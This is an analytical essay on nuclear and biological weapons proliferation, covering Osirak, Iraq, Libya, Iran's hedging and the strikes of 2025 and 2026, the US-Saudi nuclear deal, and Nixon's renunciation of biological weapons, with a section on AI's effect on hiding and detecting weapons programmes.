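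He also thinks the strike may have made Saddam want a bomb more. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while Iraq worked at sites it had not declared.

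*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the strike on Osirak had "mixed effects". It triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Braut-Hegghammer described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife).

Everyone agrees that the programme grew after 1981, but estimates of its size vary widely. Reiter gives 400 scientists and $400 million before the strike, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports a tenfold increase in both scientists and money. According to History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, put the staff at 12,000 within six years of the strike. His figure is the least credible, since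 Saddam's son-in-law, who also left Iraq, called him a "professional liar". Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) puts Iraq's spending at only about $1 billion. The larger sums may include costs that Hymans leaves out.

A preventive strike makes sense only if it lowers the target's chance of getting the bomb. If Iraq had no real weapons programme before Israel's strike in 1981, that chance was already small. The strike might, for example, have raised it from 0.2 to 0.3 by making Saddam more determined. Nobody knows the true numbers, but a strike that delays a programme can still be a mistake if it also turns a vague ambition into a firm decision.

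Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with few facilities may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel, as Iran had by then, can rebuild sooner and may speed up its program.

### What Iraq got for its money

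Iraq bought sensitive equipment for its secret programme from Japan, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Reiter considers West German enrichment technology perhaps the most important purchase. Despite all this foreign help, Iraq had produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium by 1991, none of it highly enriched. Robert Kelley, a former international inspector quoted by Hymans, called the programme "a spectacular failure".

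Hymans blames Iraq's failure on the way Saddam's government treated its scientists. The Israeli strike had angered them, and at first they worked on the bomb with enthusiasm, but years of distrust, divisive tactics and bullying by their leaders wore this down. The programme also came to depend on unreliable suppliers who exploited it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within months from reactor fuel that France and Russia had supplied, and made almost no progress. When the American bombing began, the government made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields.

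Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies discovered the size of the programme only after the war. Many experts then concluded that Saddam had been months away from a bomb. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iraq could have had one in 1994 at the earliest. Jafar estimated that Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb in 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer writes that by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons, while Hymans thinks it would have taken longer than even the agency estimated. Reiter's evidence supports some caution about how close Iraq was, because Iraqi scientists also had not solved all the problems of designing a weapon.

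Still, the programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war. Iraq is therefore good evidence that a badly run programme is slow, but weaker evidence that it would have failed if left alone. Hymans replies that the war can't be treated as unrelated to the programme's problems, since Saddam chose to invade before he had a bomb, probably because he had given up on his scientists. That is plausible, but it depends on guessing what Saddam thought.

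American officials had missed one large secret Iraqi programme, so they spent the 1990s suspecting that Iraq was hiding another. Hymans considers this fear a main reason for the 2003 invasion.

### Libya's unopened crates

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), dates Libya's effort from 1970, when it did not have even a research reactor. It acquired one later, but its most important purchases came from A. Q. Khan. Khan had taken enrichment technology to Pakistan from URENCO, a European company he had worked for in the Netherlands, and he sold it abroad through a network of middlemen and workshops. In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant from him, and it also received drawings of a weapon.

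Libya came as close as any state has to buying a nuclear programme ready-made, but it made almost no progress with it. When inspectors came to remove the equipment, much of it was still in its original packing crates. The American commission that later reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction warned against assuming that a state able to buy the parts could also make them work.

Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that he would give up Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion that March, which began at about the time Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. In October Western governments stopped a ship carrying enrichment equipment to Libya, so Gaddafi knew they had found his supplier. But he had wanted to end Libya's isolation for years. The United Nations had imposed sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an American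 airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and the United States had its own. Braut-Hegghammer lists Libya among the states that have offered Washington their nuclear capabilities in exchange for better relations.

Fear of invasion may well explain why the talks succeeded in 2003 and not earlier. A programme that has produced nothing in thirty years is also easier to trade away than one about to produce a bomb. Gaddafi gave up little military power and got sanctions lifted in return.

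### Why later projects did worse

Iraq and Libya fit a pattern that surprised many experts, in which later nuclear weapons projects did worse than earlier ones. Hymans counts seventeen projects in which a country's top leaders clearly committed themselves to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only Pakistan's, South Africa's and North Korea's had succeeded when he wrote, in about seventeen years on average, and Iran's outcome was uncertain. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been quicker, because most of those states had years of experience with research reactors, whereas the Americans, Soviets and British had started with almost none.

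Wealth doesn't explain the pattern either. The states that failed had an average income of $5,520 per person (in 1990 dollars) when they started, compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded.

Hymans thinks the difference lies in management. Building a bomb requires many scientists and engineers to do careful work for years, and they do it well when they control their own work and can tell their superiors when something is wrong. In countries with strong institutions, politicians cannot easily overrule them on technical matters. In countries where one ruler dominates the state, officials expect him to interfere, and they promote loyal people over competent ones. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more likely he is to meddle. Most of the later projects were in countries with rulers like this.

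China under Mao Zedong looks like a counterexample, since it tested a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, whom he treats as a lucky exception because he put expertise above political loyalty and said he was there "to serve the experts and their work". Nie finished three years ahead of schedule and two years before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists to work on farms and crippled China's nuclear submarine project. But good management was not the only reason for China's success, since the Soviet Union had given it extensive nuclear help in the late 1950s.

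The averages also combine widely different cases. By Hymans's count, South Africa took five years, Pakistan eighteen and North Korea twenty-nine, or twenty-six if he accepted its 2006 test, which he considers a failure. The six abandoned projects ended for very different reasons. South Korea stopped under American pressure, and Brazil stopped when civilian leaders took control of the programme. Iraq's project ended after the country lost a war, and Syria's after Israel bombed its suspected reactor in 2007. Only Libya and Yugoslavia plainly failed through their own lack of progress.

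Hymans argues against crediting the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the slowdown, which began in the 1970s, because inspections were feeble until the early 1990s. But other outside pressure could explain part of the slowdown. American officials used loans and reactor sales, not inspectors, to stop the South Korean project in 1975, and supplier states began to tighten their export rules in 1974. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Hymans's book, Matthew Fuhrmann wanted him to pay closer attention to such alternative explanations, and Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures. Hymans is probably right that bad management slows projects, but he has less evidence that it makes them fail.

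If he is right, the countries that could build a bomb fastest are well-governed ones such as South Korea and Japan, as Michael Chase points out in the same reviews. Both are American allies that have so far decided not to build one. The governments that most wanted the bomb after 1970 were often bad at building it, so forecasts based only on intentions are about as likely to be wrong as those based only on technology.

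### Skill that documents do not carry

Pakistan and Libya both used enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan. Libya had his equipment and drawings, but Pakistan also had Khan himself and a trained workforce around him. Libya mainly lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a job and working with people who already know how to do it.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on such skill more than most people suppose. Weapons designers told them that they relied on judgement built up over years, which newcomers learned from experienced colleagues. If a country stopped designing and testing weapons, its experts would eventually retire without successors, and anyone who later wanted a new weapon would have to work out much of the craft again, even with the old documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this possibility the "uninvention"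 of nuclear weapons. Hymans likes the idea as a slow way to disarm, in which governments lose interest in the bomb, cut the laboratories' budgets and let the practical knowledge disappear.

Britain's experience supports the view that missing skill slows a bomb project. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain needed six years from the start of its own project, twice as long as the United States by Hymans's count. The Soviet Union took four years, even with a detailed description of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs. However, both countries also had to build large plants after a ruinous war, so missing skill can explain only part of the time they took. Several states have learned to make the bomb with little or no help, so others could presumably relearn it if the skill decayed. Having to relearn it would delay a new weapon by some years but not prevent it.

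### Does outside help matter?

Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* presents evidence that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they received sensitive assistance, meaning help with making fissile material or with the weapon itself. France gave such help to Israel, and China gave it to Pakistan. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* argues that ordinary civilian cooperation also raises the risk of proliferation, especially when the recipient later faces a security threat, because its leaders come to think that a bomb is within reach.

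Part of this link must come from demand, since states that want the bomb look for help. But demand probably doesn't explain all of it, because Pakistan would have waited much longer for the bomb without Khan's years in the Netherlands. Hymans accepts that foreign help can greatly speed up a well-run project, but he thinks it does little for a badly run one and may even set it back.

Hymans's best illustrations come from countries that relied more on foreign experts or training abroad than on imported equipment. In 1948 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter in charge of a secret project to produce controlled fusion, a possible source of energy. Richter claimed success, and Perón announced it to the world before it became clear that Richter had misread his experiment. Perón could not tell a good foreign expert from a bad one, and by backing Richter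 he lost the support of Argentine physicists who could. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to Western laboratories from the early 1950s. Thousands of its scientists and engineers later emigrated, and one physicist who returned, Ivan Supek, became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's (2013) review of Hymans's book notes that after India's 1974 test, President Tito ordered his generals to produce a bomb too, but they failed to deliver one.

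Kroenig and Fuhrmann are probably right that foreign help raises a state's odds of getting nuclear weapons on average, and Hymans is probably right that the effect varies widely between states. Export controls are useful either way. They slow down competent states that can't buy what they need, and they make every state's program more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

### Artificial intelligence and hidden programmes

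A general-purpose AI model might supply some of the expertise that Libya could not buy, but it might also help inspectors find what a state is hiding. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) presents a simple model of this contest. It gives states' ability to hide a weapons programme today a score of 20, and everyone else's ability to detect one a score of 50. In the model, most secret programmes get caught when the detection score is well above the hiding score.

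They expect the score for hiding to rise smoothly, because companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, until it reaches a ceiling set by physical limits. They expect the score for detection to rise in jumps, usually after a shock. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network and Libya's purchases led to better tracking of trade. The table gives their estimates of the chance that at least one secret attempt to build a bomb escapes detection within ten years.

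| Ability to hide doubles about every | Detection improves as in the past | Same, if attempts rise when hiding is easy | Large early investment in detection | Same, if attempts rise when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

Spending early on detection almost removes the risk if AI improves slowly, but makes little difference in the fastest case. For that case, Allison and Herzog recommend controls on AI models and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

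The paper presents its model as a way to organise thinking, not as a prediction. The model starts with ten advanced states, each with a 0.5 per cent chance a year of beginning a secret programme. That makes half an attempt per decade on average, so even if none were ever detected, the risk would be only about 39 per cent. The most alarming figure, 76 per cent, depends heavily on the assumption that the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its starting level once hiding becomes easy. That could happen, but Sweden, Japan and many others declined to build a bomb for reasons that had little to do with the chance of getting caught.

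The model also has no separate step for completing the weapon. By Hymans's count, only three in ten of the projects begun since 1970 had succeeded, and at that rate the 33 per cent in the table would fall to about 11 per cent. Allison and Herzog would object that AI may raise the success rate by replacing scarce skill. They discuss the more sceptical view that states will struggle to fit new technology into their weapons programmes, and answer that AI is already so widely used that most countries will have people who know how to work with it. This answer is reasonable for Libya, which had too few experts, but less convincing for Iraq, which imprisoned Jafar, a capable physicist, for two years.

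## Iran: a state that stopped short and was attacked

Iran had the skilled workforce that Libya lacked, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent in its own plants. Nobody has shown that its leaders decided at any time after 2003 to build a bomb. Iran hedged for two decades and got much closer to a weapon than Sweden ever did. Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

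### The weapons work that stopped in 2003

American analysts forecast an Iranian bomb as early as 1974, when the shah was a close ally and the United States was helping with his civilian nuclear programme. *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) recounts that if the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries, particularly India, had gone ahead with nuclear weapons, the analysts had "no doubt Iran will follow suit". A revolution overthrew the shah in 1979, so the forecast was never tested.

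In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two undisclosed sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and follow the Additional Protocol, and the three governments affirmed its right to a civilian programme. Iran kept to the protocol for about two years.

American intelligence agencies still believed in 2005 that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. After receiving new information in the first half of 2007, they judged that November, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They also judged, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding the enrichment that Iran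 had declared. Most readers missed the footnote, although the Bush administration was trying to stop the declared enrichment. Treverton thinks the main conclusion has held up, and senior officials were still repeating it in early 2012. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached a similar view of the organised weapons work.

The 2007 estimate attributed the halt mainly to international pressure, and inferred that Iran was weighing benefits against drawbacks instead of rushing to a weapon. The United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq in March 2003, so part of that pressure may well have been fear of a US invasion.

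### The 2015 agreement and enrichment to 60 per cent

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. American officials estimated that under the agreement Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Critics complained that the limits would eventually expire.

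President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Iran began exceeding them the next year. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Solingen's theory can explain some of this, because the Iranian government that signed the agreement had promised voters relief from sanctions, and the withdrawal took away the relief it had received in return for restraint.

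Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but nearly all the separation is done by the time it reaches 60 per cent. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 60 per cent there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235, and at 90 per cent one for every nine. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). About 265 kilograms of that is uranium-235. The agency's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock could in principle supply about ten.

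### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the 13th. Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants other than the one at Isfahan.

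The agency's inspectors left Iran at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which maintains that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran. These dates come from the Persian version of the agency's report of 13 November 2026, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*.

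American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in late February 2026. According to International Intrigue's *US spies grilled in Congress*, reporters on both sides sounded hopeful when the last round ended. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his Tehran compound.

Trump justified the attack by citing an "imminent threat". His director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, gave Congress two accounts of what Iran had been doing. In written testimony for 18 March, quoted in Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*, she said the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. The next day she said Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and intended to rebuild (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered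 to HPSCI*). Both statements could be true if Iran meant to rebuild its enrichment plants but had not begun, in which case the threat was real but hardly imminent.

Iran answered the attack with missiles and drones and closed the Strait of Hormuz. In June Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under the draft Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. On 22 June Vice-President JD Vance said that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return (The Straits Times, *Vance hails 'good foundation' for Iran deal after direct talks*, 2026). The ceasefire then collapsed. In early December, Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials* (2026) described a continuing naval blockade and drone warfare. President Masoud Pezeshkian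 said on 4 December that Iran was still ready to talk, though the other side had attacked it three times during earlier discussions.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in twenty years. That autumn, the agency could visit only the Bushehr power station, which Russia helped to build. Its November report said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency lacked the information to do so, which doesn't mean that anyone has found a diversion.

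The 440.9-kilogram figure is therefore almost eighteen months old. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In November the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels there. It also said it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran may be moving uranium towards that plant.

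Iran has an understandable reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites, apart from any wish to hide a weapons programme. In Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, says Tehran fears that what inspectors learn would reach Israel and the United States and help them choose targets. Stalin's government could have made the same objection to the Baruch Plan. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the same article, sees the Bushehr visits as an easy gesture that keeps diplomacy alive while Iran keeps its leverage over the underground sites.

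### The debate in Tehran

For more than twenty years Iranian diplomats cited Khamenei's fatwa, a religious ruling, as proof that Iran would not build nuclear weapons. The fatwa does not easily explain Iran's restraint, because Khamenei had been supreme leader since 1989 and the weapons work that stopped in 2003 took place under him. Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*, a Turkish analysis, notes that the ruling was also politically useful, since it let Iran run an advanced programme while claiming that weapons were a red line. The fatwa may still have made it harder to change course, because anyone who called for a bomb was openly disagreeing with the leader.

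His death removed that obstacle. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not appeared in public since the February strike and has neither confirmed nor overturned the ruling. The calls for a bomb had already begun. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the elder Khamenei, said that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building one, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. They became more common after February:

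| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| By 19 October | Hassan Qashqavi, parliament's national security committee | The new leader could issue a different ruling |
| By 19 October | Hossein Marashi, reformist politician | Defending the country matters more than enrichment |
| Early November | Mohsen Rezaei, head of the Supreme National Security Council | Asks whether Iran would keep its doctrine if war resumed |
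| 9 November | Esmaeil Baghaei, foreign ministry spokesman | Iran remains committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 12 November | Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the leader | Iran should consider leaving the treaty |
| 21 November | Abbas Araghchi, foreign minister | Doctrine "has not changed" |
| 22 November | General Mohammad Jafar Asadi | Religious rulings on making the bomb could change |

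The two October statements come from a Financial Times article that LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, summarised. Press TV's *Iran's Assembly of Experts* (2026) reported the clerics' call, Hindustan Times' *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* reported Araghchi's interview, and Shafaq News' *Iranian general* reported Asadi's remarks.

Isfahani (2026) argues in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* that Tehran is already racing towards a weapon. His best evidence is a directive published in Mojtaba Khamenei's name on 31 October, which ordered responses to threats with "no geographical limit" and so discarded his father's 2,000-kilometre cap on missile range. The directive shows that the new leadership will drop one of the old limits, but it is weak evidence of a decision to build a bomb, because longer-range missiles can carry conventional warheads. Public calls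 for a bomb are also weak evidence, because a government that had secretly decided to build one would more likely stay silent. The state organises many of the rallies that demand a bomb, and a government that wants sanctions lifted has good reason to let foreigners hear the demand.

Araghchi also said that Russia and China opposed a change of doctrine. Neither has defended Iran in the war, but losing its remaining partners would hurt Iran.

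### Did hedging invite attack?

Balance-of-power theory would have predicted an Iranian bomb long ago, because Iran's main enemies, Israel and the United States, both have nuclear weapons and Iran has no ally willing to fight for it. Debs and Monteiro's model fits the case better, since it predicts that rivals will attack such a state before it can build a bomb. But it also implies that a government that foresees the attack will not start a weapons program. Iran kept enriching uranium, presumably because its leaders thought they could stop just short of a weapon without provoking an attack.

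Hedging offers two benefits. A state can trade restraint for concessions, and it can deter enemies by being able to arm quickly. Iran did trade restraint, with the Europeans in 2003 and for sanctions relief in 2015. It was still trying in 2026, when Iranian officials raised the possibility of diluting the uranium in exchange for an end to sanctions and access to frozen money. But Iran could not rely on the other side to keep a deal, as the United States showed in 2018 when it withdrew from the 2015 agreement. Hedging also plainly failed as a deterrent, since Iran was attacked.

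The short path to a bomb that was supposed to impress Iran's enemies may even have harmed Iran, because it gave them less time to react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that Iran will decide to build a bomb. If building it takes a year, Israel might have a 90 per cent chance of noticing in time to strike, which leaves a 2 per cent risk that Iran gets a bomb undetected. If it takes two weeks, that chance might fall to 40 per cent, and the risk would rise to 12 per cent. Iran's intentions are the same in both cases, but the risk is six times as high in the second, which gives Israel more reason to attack first.

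This argument fits June 2025 well. When the attack began, Iran had its largest known stock of 60 per cent uranium and had just declared another enrichment plant. American intelligence agencies had no new finding that Iran had decided to build a weapon. They had found no weapons programme in their 2025 threat assessment, as the Libertarian Institute, an advocacy group, points out.

Closeness to a bomb explains the February 2026 attack less well. Iran's main enrichment plants were already in ruins, so if closeness had been the only reason to attack, the danger should have fallen. One possible explanation is that Iran's uranium had survived and nobody outside the country could check on it, so Iran might have been able to build a bomb with less warning than it seemed. Another is that attacking had become less risky. Gabbard told Congress that the 2025 war had weakened Iran and its allied armed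 groups. The attackers also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, a goal they could have had even if Iran had no nuclear programme.

Japan has hedged for over fifty years, and nobody has bombed it. Under its American security guarantee, any neighbour that tried would face a war with the United States. Hedging therefore seems to be safest for the states that need it least. An isolated state with strong enemies takes on the risks of a nuclear programme without the protection of a weapon. Many Iranian hardliners have concluded this and cite North Korea as the model. They rarely explain how Iran would survive the months between deciding to build a bomb and having a usable one, when Israeli and American aircraft can reach its sites.

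### Whether force delays a bomb or brings it closer

The case for force is that Iran has no known bomb and fewer working centrifuges than it had in June 2025. If Iran was going to build a weapon eventually, each year it spends on repairs delays that weapon by a year, and its government might change in the meantime. Trump told reporters on 4 November that he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer".

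The opposing argument is that Iran already had almost everything it needed to build a bomb except a decision to do so, and the attacks may lead it to make that decision. The advocates of a bomb whom Araghchi described argue that the existing policy failed to protect the nuclear sites, which is hard to deny. The attacks also killed the leader who had forbidden nuclear weapons and ended the inspections that would have revealed a rush to build them. Reiter made a similar argument about the Israeli strike on Iraq in 1981, but Iraq was then much further from a bomb than Iran was in 2025.

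Both effects can be real at once, and then the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without strikes Iran had a 5 per cent chance each year of deciding to build a weapon and would have needed one year to finish, while with strikes the yearly chance rises to 20 per cent but the work takes four years.

| Years after the strikes | Chance of a bomb without strikes | Chance of a bomb with strikes |
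|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 19% | 20% |
| 10 | 37% | 74% |

In this example the strikes look like a complete success for the first few years and a serious mistake after ten, so late 2026, eighteen months after the first attack, would be too early to judge them. If the uranium is intact and the hidden plant at Isfahan works, the delay is much shorter than four years, and the strikes look worse from the start.

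The attackers could bomb again whenever Iran made progress, as a supporter of force might reply, but they would have to know about the progress, which has become harder, and be willing to fight another war. Vance blamed the war for the Republican losses in the midterm elections of November 2026. Trump defended the strikes the same day but admitted that the war had raised costs.

The most useful evidence would be the date of any decision to build a nuclear weapon. If Iranian records or defectors show that the leadership ordered one before 13 June 2025, the strikes interrupted a bomb that Iran would have built anyway. If the leadership gave the order after that date and cited the attacks as its reason, that would support the view that the attacks prompted the decision. The Isfahan plant doesn't support that view, because Iran declared it the day before the bombing.

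Some signs of a decision could appear sooner. Renewed work on warhead design, or moving 60 per cent uranium to an undeclared plant, would be much stronger evidence than anything the Assembly of Experts has said. So would formal notice that Iran was leaving the treaty, although a government might give notice as a bargaining move. If Iran instead diluted the uranium and readmitted inspectors, it would look as though it was still weighing drawbacks and benefits, as American analysts thought it was in 2007. Supporters of force would credit the bombing, though Iran accepted stricter limits in 2015 without a war.

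### Saudi Arabia's response

Forecasters have long expected an Iranian bomb to lead to a Saudi one. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman warned in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did. Iran has not acquired them, so the prediction remains untested. So far, Saudi Arabia has sought American help in gaining the ability to enrich uranium.

On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a thirty-year agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. Saudi enrichment would at first stay below 5 per cent, and could rise to 20 per cent after further study and another written agreement (World Israel News' *US intel warns Saudis haven't ruled out nuclear weapons* (2026)). Trump says the deal does not allow enrichment, which is true only in that the United States would still have to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*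 (2026) objects that Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the Additional Protocol, and that a substitute arrangement seems to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. Two side letters remain classified.

Trump sent the Saudi civilian nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August. It will take effect after 14 December unless both houses vote against it, and Trump could veto their resolution, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, complained that the United States was trying to stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon while encouraging another.

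The timing of Saudi Arabia's nuclear agreement with the United States only loosely fits the idea that Iran's hedging led Saudi Arabia to hedge too, starting a chain reaction. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, which opposes the agreement, traces the talks to 2008, ten years before the crown prince's warning and long before Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Saudi Arabia concluded the talks when Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins. American intelligence agencies did report in September that Riyadh had not ruled out nuclear weapons, though they did not say it had decided to build them.

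Saudi Arabia's warning that it would match Iran also helps it bargain. The Biden administration was offering it a formal security guarantee and nuclear assistance if it normalised relations with Israel. The 2026 agreement provides the assistance without that condition, at least in the signed text. The Trump administration argues that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China or Russia. Saudi Arabia's actions are roughly what one would expect from a state that wanted both protection and the capacity to build a bomb later. If it simply wanted a bomb to answer Iran's, it would have little reason to put its nuclear industry under an American agreement for thirty years.

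The United Arab Emirates, just across the Gulf from Iran, permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington. Saudi Arabia also has Iran as a rival and the United States as a partner, but it made the opposite choice about latency, so the Iranian threat alone cannot explain that choice. If Iran does test a weapon, Saudi Arabia will still need years to build enrichment plants and train people to run them, unless another state sells or lends it a bomb. The United States would have that time to offer the guarantee it withheld in 2026.

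## Biological weapons: American renunciation and Soviet cheating

Inspectors lost sight of Iran's uranium in 2025, but they knew how much to look for, because enriching it had taken large plants and years of work. Biological weapons are cheaper to develop and easier to hide. The laboratories and skills needed to make them are also used in medicine and farming, so finding those proves little. Yet the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return, and nobody has shown that most other states ever built any. If ability and rivalry were enough to make states acquire weapons, biological weapons should have spread further than nuclear ones. The Soviet Union, however, signed a treaty in 1972 banning biological weapons while secretly expanding its programme.

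### Why Nixon ended the American programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain had already given up its programme without announcing it, perhaps in the late 1950s.

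The American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, but Nixon's advisers decided that the country did not need it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons. The National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). (The article wrongly says that Nixon stopped all research.) The United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons, whose effects are quicker and easier to predict than those of an epidemic.

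Meselson and other critics also warned that American work on biological weapons would make them more attractive to poorer states. A cheap alternative to nuclear weapons might help a country that had none far more than it would help one with thousands of warheads, and each American success showed others that biological weapons worked. On this argument, renouncing them protected American power by discouraging poorer states from seeking the one means of mass killing they could afford.

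Nixon was under pressure at home as well. Critics of the Vietnam War objected to American use of herbicides and tear gas there, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah after a nerve gas test. But this pressure alone can't explain the decision. Most of it concerned chemical weapons, yet Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation and gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought he could do without.

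### The treaty and the Soviet expansion

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, separate from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until March 1971. That August, the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The drafts left out the British proposal's ban on research and its provision for inspections. States began signing the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

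At the end of 1971, a few months after the two governments had settled the text, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's programme. Leitenberg (2014) gives this date in his testimony to the American Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. It included at least seven or eight standby factories for use in a major war.

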